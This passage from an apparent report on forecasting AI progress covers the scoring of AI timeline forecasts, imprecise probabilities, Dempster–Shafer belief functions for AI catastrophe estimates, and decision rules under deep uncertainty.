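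None of this tests calibration, because a scenario is one detailed path and nobody expects all of it to happen. The grading shows whether the path was too fast or too slow, but not whether the authors gave fast paths too much probability. The authors' later views also did not match the grading well. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if the growth of computing power slowed. By late 2026 the group considered 2027 the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher.

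### Correcting for past mistakes

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too slow.

Some forecasts have been too high, however. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2%. Whether a forecast looks too high or too low also depends on which outcome is measured. Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research work. He and Todd could both be right if AI's test scores have risen faster than most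 people expected but its usefulness in research has risen more slowly than the scores suggest.

Correcting forecasts by expecting faster progress next time is risky when exponential growth might stop. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability*, gave 27 language models the early part of 50 simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast the rest. New infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models made worse forecasts because they recognised the exponential growth and extended it further. When the growth was linear before the fall, more capable models did better.

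In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian inflation for the late 1980s. Its output included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise prices, but its forecasts followed the trend, and their medians were about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues could see this problem only because they scored the whole forecast. A Brier score checks one threshold, such as whether the record horizon reaches 167 hours. The *continuous ranked probability score* adds up the Brier penalties at every threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give 20% to a record of 100 hours, but one gives the remaining 80% to 200 hours and the other gives it to 5,000 hours. If the record ends at 150 hours, they get the same Brier score at the 167-hour threshold, because both gave an 80% chance of reaching it. Their continuous scores are 34 and 3,106 hours, and lower is better.

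The size of that difference depends on the scale. If the scores count doublings instead of hours, the second forecaster is about 11 times worse rather than 91. Merrill and colleagues found that, in a strategy game, more capable models tended to have better Brier scores but worse continuous scores at long horizons. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on yes-or-no questions about AI and still be very wrong about how far AI will advance.

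### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no one can tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate rare risks. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of a better average score than G.

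Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They assume that F and G forecast different events, but in most tournaments people answer the same questions, which greatly changes the number needed. The recalculated figures below are this report's, not Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Write ε for G's minimum of 1%. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score, and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier score. The number of forecasts each of them needs is

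N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference on one forecast) / (expected advantage)²,

because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average only 5% of the time.

When forecasters F and G are scored on different events, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the variances of each score. Each variance is about 1/4 under the logarithmic rule and 7/180 under the Brier rule. When F and G are scored on the same events, their scores are identical unless the true probability is below 1%, so the variance of the difference falls to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 under the Brier rule.

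| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, recalculated | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same events | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| The same events, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

(The last two rows are rough, because with so few rare events actually happening, the normal approximation isn't very accurate.)

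Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote has the right powers of ε but leaves out the constants, and it uses a variance of 0.1 for both scores. This makes their figure for the logarithmic score about 20 times too low and their Brier figure about half what it should be. The correct figures would support their argument more strongly. The assumption that F and G forecast different events matters far more than these errors. Most of the variation in a forecaster's score comes from luck on ordinary events with probabilities like 40%. If F and G forecast the same events, they have the same luck, and it cancels out when their scores are compared.

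A hundred thousand shared questions is still far more than any person will answer, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a general track record reveals almost nothing about rare events. But their claim that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong, because anyone can collect the events a forecaster gave a 1% chance and count how many happened. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So 300 such forecasts without a single event would be fairly good evidence that the forecaster's 1% was too high. For forecasts of one in 10,000, the same test takes about 30,000 forecasts.

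An insurer or an aviation regulator can collect data on 300 comparable rare events, but nobody can do so for human extinction caused by AI. A forecaster's record on 300 unlikely accidents or bank failures would show only how well they forecast accidents and bank failures.

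## Ranges, belief functions and other substitutes for a single number

Suppose a language model has solved 500 of 1,000 tasks picked at random from a large collection, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance of solving the next one. After a quick look at METR's chart, the same forecaster also gives 50% to the one-month question. Both forecasts will get the same Brier score whatever happens, but the forecaster has far more evidence for the one about the next task.

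### The weight of evidence

Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability*, where he called the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he was still unsure, after much thought, how important weight was.

A forecaster can express weight by estimating how far new evidence would move the probability. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen no results gives the next trial a 50% chance of success, and one success raises this to 67%. After 500 successes in 1,000 trials the probability is also 50%, but another success raises it only to 50.05%. Philosophers call a probability *resilient* if new evidence would hardly change it.

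For the one-month question, a forecaster might report 50% and add that METR's next reading is equally likely to move it to 70% or 30%. The possible changes have to average to zero, because someone who expects their probability to rise on average should raise it now.

The American economist Frank Knight made a sharper distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, also published in 1921. Some bottles burst when a company makes champagne, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the company can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this *risk*. When a company decides whether to build a new factory, it may have no similar past cases to count. He called this *uncertainty* and thought business owners earn their profits by bearing it. Economists now often call it *Knightian uncertainty*.

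The one-month question is more like the factory example than the champagne example, though forecasters have several years of measurements. De Finetti would have said the two examples differ only in degree.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which the amount of evidence seems to matter. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

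| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know how many red balls there are. For the same reason, they would rather bet on "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow".

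No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Choosing red over black implies that red is more probable, but choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies that black is, since yellow adds the same amount to both options. These choices also break Savage's condition that a result common to two options must not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg reported that when he explained this, many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices.

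Someone might similarly prefer a bet on 50 of a roulette wheel's 100 slots to a bet on "yes" in the one-month question, and also to a bet on "no". The earlier method of finding a forecaster's credence through comparisons with a wheel doesn't produce a single number for this person.

### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories of *imprecise probability*, in which an opinion can be a set of probability distributions. An event's *lower probability* is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. When evidence arrives, the forecaster updates every distribution by Bayes' rule.

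In the earlier example of model averaging, three ways of weighting an accelerating, a steady and a levelling curve gave probabilities of 41%, 63% and 75% for "yes". A forecaster who can't choose between these weightings can keep all three and report a range from 41% to 75%.

For each curve, the table gives an invented probability that METR will publish a reading of at least 80 hours by the end of April 2027.

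| Curve | Probability of such a reading | "Yes" after the reading | "Yes" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Steady | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| Levelling off | 10% | 40% | 7% |

Applying Bayes' rule to each weighting separately gives these results:

| Weights (accelerating, steady, levelling) | "Yes" now | After the reading | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 41% | 86% | 19% |
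| Equal | 63% | 93% | 30% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 75% | 95% | 38% |

The range is now 34 points wide and would narrow to 9 points after the reading, or to 19 without it. The forecaster doesn't say how likely each weighting is to be right, because averaging over the weightings would produce a single number again.

Walley interpreted the two ends of the range as prices. This forecaster would pay up to $41 for a ticket that pays $100 if the answer is "yes", and would sell one for $75 or more. Between those prices they would do neither. De Finetti had required people to name one price at which they would both buy and sell.

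A bookmaker still can't make a Dutch book against the forecaster, because every bet the forecaster accepts, and every combination of those bets, has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in the set.

### Ranges that are too wide, or get wider

The forecaster has to decide which distributions to include, and a very cautious choice can make learning impossible, a problem philosophers call *inertia*. Suppose they allow every possible weighting, including 100% on the levelling curve. Bayes' rule can't reduce that 100%, because the other curves then have zero weight, which no evidence can raise. The range for "yes" would now run from the levelling curve's 10% to the accelerating curve's 95%, and after a reading of 80 hours it would still run from 40% to 97%.

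Walley suggested a way to avoid it for repeated trials. He kept the two imaginary results of Laplace's rule but allowed any split between success and failure. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds runs from

s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2).

Before any trials the range is 0% to 100%. After 6 successes in 10 it is 50% to 67%, and after 600 in 1,000 it is 59.9% to 60.1%. The width of the range shows the weight of the evidence. But someone still has to choose how many imaginary results to add, and adding 20 instead of two would make the range narrow much more slowly.

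A range can also widen when the forecaster learns something, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose an employee at METR knows the answer to the one-month question before it is public, and tosses a fair coin. She tells the forecaster only whether the coin matches the answer, with heads matching "yes" and tails matching "no".

Before her message, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 50%. If she says they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the answer is "yes", so the probability of heads becomes a range from 41% to 75%. If she says they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly when the answer is "no", and the range is 25% to 59%. The forecaster knows in advance that either message will replace an exact 50% with a range 34 points wide.

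This can give a forecaster a reason to refuse free information. Before the message, the forecaster would pay $45 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, with an expected gain of $5. After either message they would refuse, because their lower probability for heads would be below 45%. Someone with a single credence of 60% in "yes" would benefit from the message, because they would buy the ticket only if the coin matched, raising their expected gain from $5 to $7.50.

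Defenders reply that the new range is correct, because a forecaster who knows that heads and "yes" are either both true or both false would be inconsistent to give them different probabilities. I find this convincing as a point about belief, but refusing the ticket still has a cost.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that credences should be *sharp*, meaning single numbers. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. With stakes chosen to suit the range from 41% to 75%, they could be:

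- Bet A wins $12 if the answer is "no" and loses $10 if it is "yes".
- Bet B wins $12 if the answer is "yes" and loses $10 if it is "no".

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $2. But bet A has an expected loss of $4.50 if the probability of "yes" is 75%, and bet B has an expected loss of about $1 if it is 41%. A forecaster who accepts only bets that are favourable at every probability in the range will refuse both and give up the guaranteed $2. A forecaster with a single probability would accept at least one, since A is favourable below about 55% and B above about 45%.

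One reply is that the forecaster should choose a plan for both bets at the start. Accepting both is better than refusing both on every probability in the range, so a sensible plan would never include two refusals. Elga objects that once the forecaster has refused bet A, their choice about bet B is the same as if nobody had offered A. It is hard to see why the earlier refusal should oblige them to accept B.

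People often let earlier choices affect later ones when both are part of a plan, so I don't think this objection is decisive. Elga's example counts heavily against refusing every bet that looks bad at some probability in the range. He also considers other rules for acting on a range and finds each implausible, but a reader could accept one of those rules and keep the range.

### A dispute about AGI timelines

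The same disagreement came up in online discussions of the AI 2027 timelines model. Eli Lifland argued that nobody can forecast AGI without estimating several quantities by intuition, and that the results are still worth publishing.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected that people's intuitions can't determine those quantities as precisely as the model requires. His objection applies even to wide distributions. A forecaster who spreads AGI's arrival over a hundred years and puts the median in exactly 2032 is very uncertain, but has still given a precise median.

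He suggested that modellers who can't find a reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50, or who find reasons on both sides and can't weigh them, should include both values and everything between. Modellers can still rule out some values. DiGiovanni, for example, trusted his own judgement that 2060 was too late for a median AGI date compared with 2030, partly because he had read a lot of research on the subject.

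His best argument is that forecasters' intuitions about elections and wars can improve through regular feedback, but nobody has had such feedback on the arrival of AGI. A good record on other questions shows that people can forecast those subjects with some precision, but it leaves open how much of that precision carries over to AGI.

Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the parameters very precisely and that much of the disagreement would remain. But he said he valued the model because it gave people a new framework for thinking about the question, and because stating its assumptions let others criticise them. This seems to me his strongest point, and the errors critics found in the code support it. DiGiovanni also praised the model's transparency, but replied that a range is quantitative too, and is more transparent if the forecaster's beliefs are imprecise.

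In another exchange, someone suggested that a forecaster with a credence of 10% to 40% should reduce the range to its midpoint, 25%. DiGiovanni answered that the midpoint gives equal weight to the reasons for the low end and the reasons for the high end. If the forecaster can't tell which reasons are stronger, they have no grounds for treating them as exactly equal either. Reporting 25% would also hide that they couldn't tell.

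The ends of the range raise a similar problem, because it is no easier to justify an endpoint of 10% rather than 8%. DiGiovanni accepts that he can't give exact rules for how precise a forecast should be. Ranges are also harder to check than single numbers. A range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong, and the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no single-number score is strictly proper for ranges, whereas the Brier score is strictly proper for single credences.

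### Belief and plausibility

*Belief functions* are another way to represent weak evidence. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into what is now called Dempster–Shafer theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976).

A person divides one unit of support among sets of possibilities. In a yes-or-no question, some may go to "yes", some to "no", and whatever the evidence doesn't assign to either answer goes to "yes or no". The *belief* in "yes" is the support for "yes" alone. Its *plausibility* is all the support that doesn't go against it, which equals 1 minus the belief in "no".

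*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends these measures for estimates of AI catastrophe. It explains them with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one of the six sides is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Lohn writes such evidence as a triplet of support for the event, support against it, and ignorance. Here the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He also gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

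A single probability can't show how much of the triplet is ignorance. Lohn's example is an estimated 25% probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The worried group gave this estimate before its discussions with the sceptics, who gave 0.1%. Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet by dividing the support for the event by the total support for and against it, leaving out the ignorance. The last column of the table instead divides the ignorance equally between the two answers.

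| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The expert in the top row has strong reasons to think that AI won't cause extinction, while the expert in the middle row has almost no evidence either way. Lohn includes the bottom row because some experts may say "probability" when they mean belief.

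However, his formula isn't a neutral way to convert evidence into probability. Applied to the bottom row, it would give extinction a probability of 100% on fairly weak evidence, just because there is no evidence against it. The two methods also give different answers for the die, 33% and 42%. Choosing between them means deciding how to treat ignorance, which is also what caused problems for the principle of indifference.

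Lohn shows that the worried group and the sceptics could have the same belief in extinction. His formula gives 25% for the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and 0.1% for [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. In that case, the groups would disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is. But he doubts this happened, because the worried group mostly gave reasons to expect extinction.

He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. Those questions would be useful even to someone who never calculates a belief function.

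### Two witnesses who disagree

The theory also has rules for combining evidence from different sources. Lohn illustrates them with an example that Shafer made famous, using suspects from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8. The other 0.2 doesn't support his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum.

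If the witnesses' reliability is independent, there are four cases:

| Who is reliable | Calculation | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 | Impossible, since they contradict each other |
| Only Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.20 | Mustard is guilty |
| Only Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 | Plum is guilty |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 | Nothing |

*Dempster's rule* removes the impossible case and divides the weights of the others by the 0.40 that remains. This gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 uncommitted. The plausibility of Mustard's guilt is 0.625. *Yager's rule* instead moves the impossible case's 0.60 to ignorance, which leaves beliefs of 0.2 and 0.15, with 0.65 uncommitted.

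The same numbers would apply if an 80% reliable analyst said "yes" to the one-month question and a 75% reliable analyst said "no". Dempster's rule would give "yes" a belief of 50% and a plausibility of 62.5%. But two AI analysts have probably studied the same METR chart, so they aren't independent. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of averaging that raises each expert's probability to a fractional power and multiplies the results.

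The combined result can depend heavily on what an expert's number means. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If the remainder represents ignorance, their evidence for catastrophe combines to give a belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder is support for "no catastrophe", Dempster's rule gives 4.2%.

Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% if the starting point is 50% and each expert's number is independent evidence. Any estimate below 50% then counts as evidence against catastrophe. That would be a mistake if the experts had started from 1% and raised their estimates to 15% and 20% because of what they learned.

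Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% probability of concussion and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain, even though both thought it very unlikely.

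The usual reply is that the result follows from the doctors' zeros. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, and if both are right about that, only the tumour is left. If each doctor is instead treated as only 90% reliable, a tenth of each doctor's support becomes ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 47% each and the tumour 1%, with 5% uncommitted.

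This solves Zadeh's example, but someone has to estimate how reliable each doctor is, and no record exists from which to estimate the reliability of experts on AI catastrophe. Lohn accepts that the different rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. Lohn also accepts that asking experts for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

### Choosing without a single number

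Whether a range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government is deciding in January 2027 how much to spend preparing for AI with a one-month horizon. The costs below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and include any damage that better preparation would have prevented.

| Option | Cost if "yes" | Cost if "no" | Expected cost at 41% | Expected cost at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
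| No preparation | 100 | 0 | 41 | 75 |
| Small programme | 55 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| Full programme | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The small programme has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 31% and 86%. The government can therefore choose it without settling on 41%, 63% or 75%. If the range were 10% to 95%, each of the three options would be best for some probability within it, and Levi's theory would allow any of the three.

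More cautious rules do give an answer. One is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost across the range. For a range of 10% to 95%, this rule favours the full programme, which costs 50 at worst, over the small one, which costs about 53 at worst.

*Maximin* ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the best worst outcome. It also favours the full programme, since the worst outcomes cost 100, 55 and 50. Unlike expected value under the principle of indifference, maximin doesn't depend on how someone divides the possibilities, because splitting a case in two doesn't change the worst one. However, it would favour the full programme even if the probability of "yes" were one in a million.

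*Minimax regret* compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. No preparation and the full programme could each cost up to 50 more than the best option. The small programme could cost at most 20 more, so the rule selects it.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to plan AI policy around a range of scenarios, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. Some investments, such as technical staff who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near future if AGI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it isn't.

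They also suggest deciding in advance which events should lead to a new assessment. One of their examples is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, which is close to the one-month threshold. But they warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

Planning for scenarios doesn't avoid probability completely, because a planner has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Sarma and colleagues warn that if planners ignore this, the possibility of a catastrophe can seem to justify almost any safety spending, which is also a weakness of maximin.

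### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord takes deep uncertainty equally seriously but expresses it with a single distribution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree so much that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

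Ord points out that forecasters with early medians often have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord thinks the median alone is misleading because someone who hears "four years" will understand "three to five years".

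Ord wants people to plan for both early and late arrival of AI. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't assume it won't. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for AI arriving soon, when they would be least ready. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take many years.

Ord gives writing a book as one example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

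DiGiovanni would presumably ask why the chance that the book will be too late is 20% rather than 10% or 40%. The answer may not affect the author's decision. Suppose the book would do twice as much good as a quicker project if it has its effect in time, and none otherwise. If the chance of being too late is anywhere from 10% to 40%, the book is worth between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as the quicker project, so the author should write it.

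If the book would do only 1.3 times as much good, it is worth between 0.78 and 1.17 times as much as the quicker project, so the range doesn't settle the choice. Ord's one in five gives 1.04, which slightly favours the book. An author who has to choose may reasonably go by that figure, but a chance of one in four would favour the quicker project.
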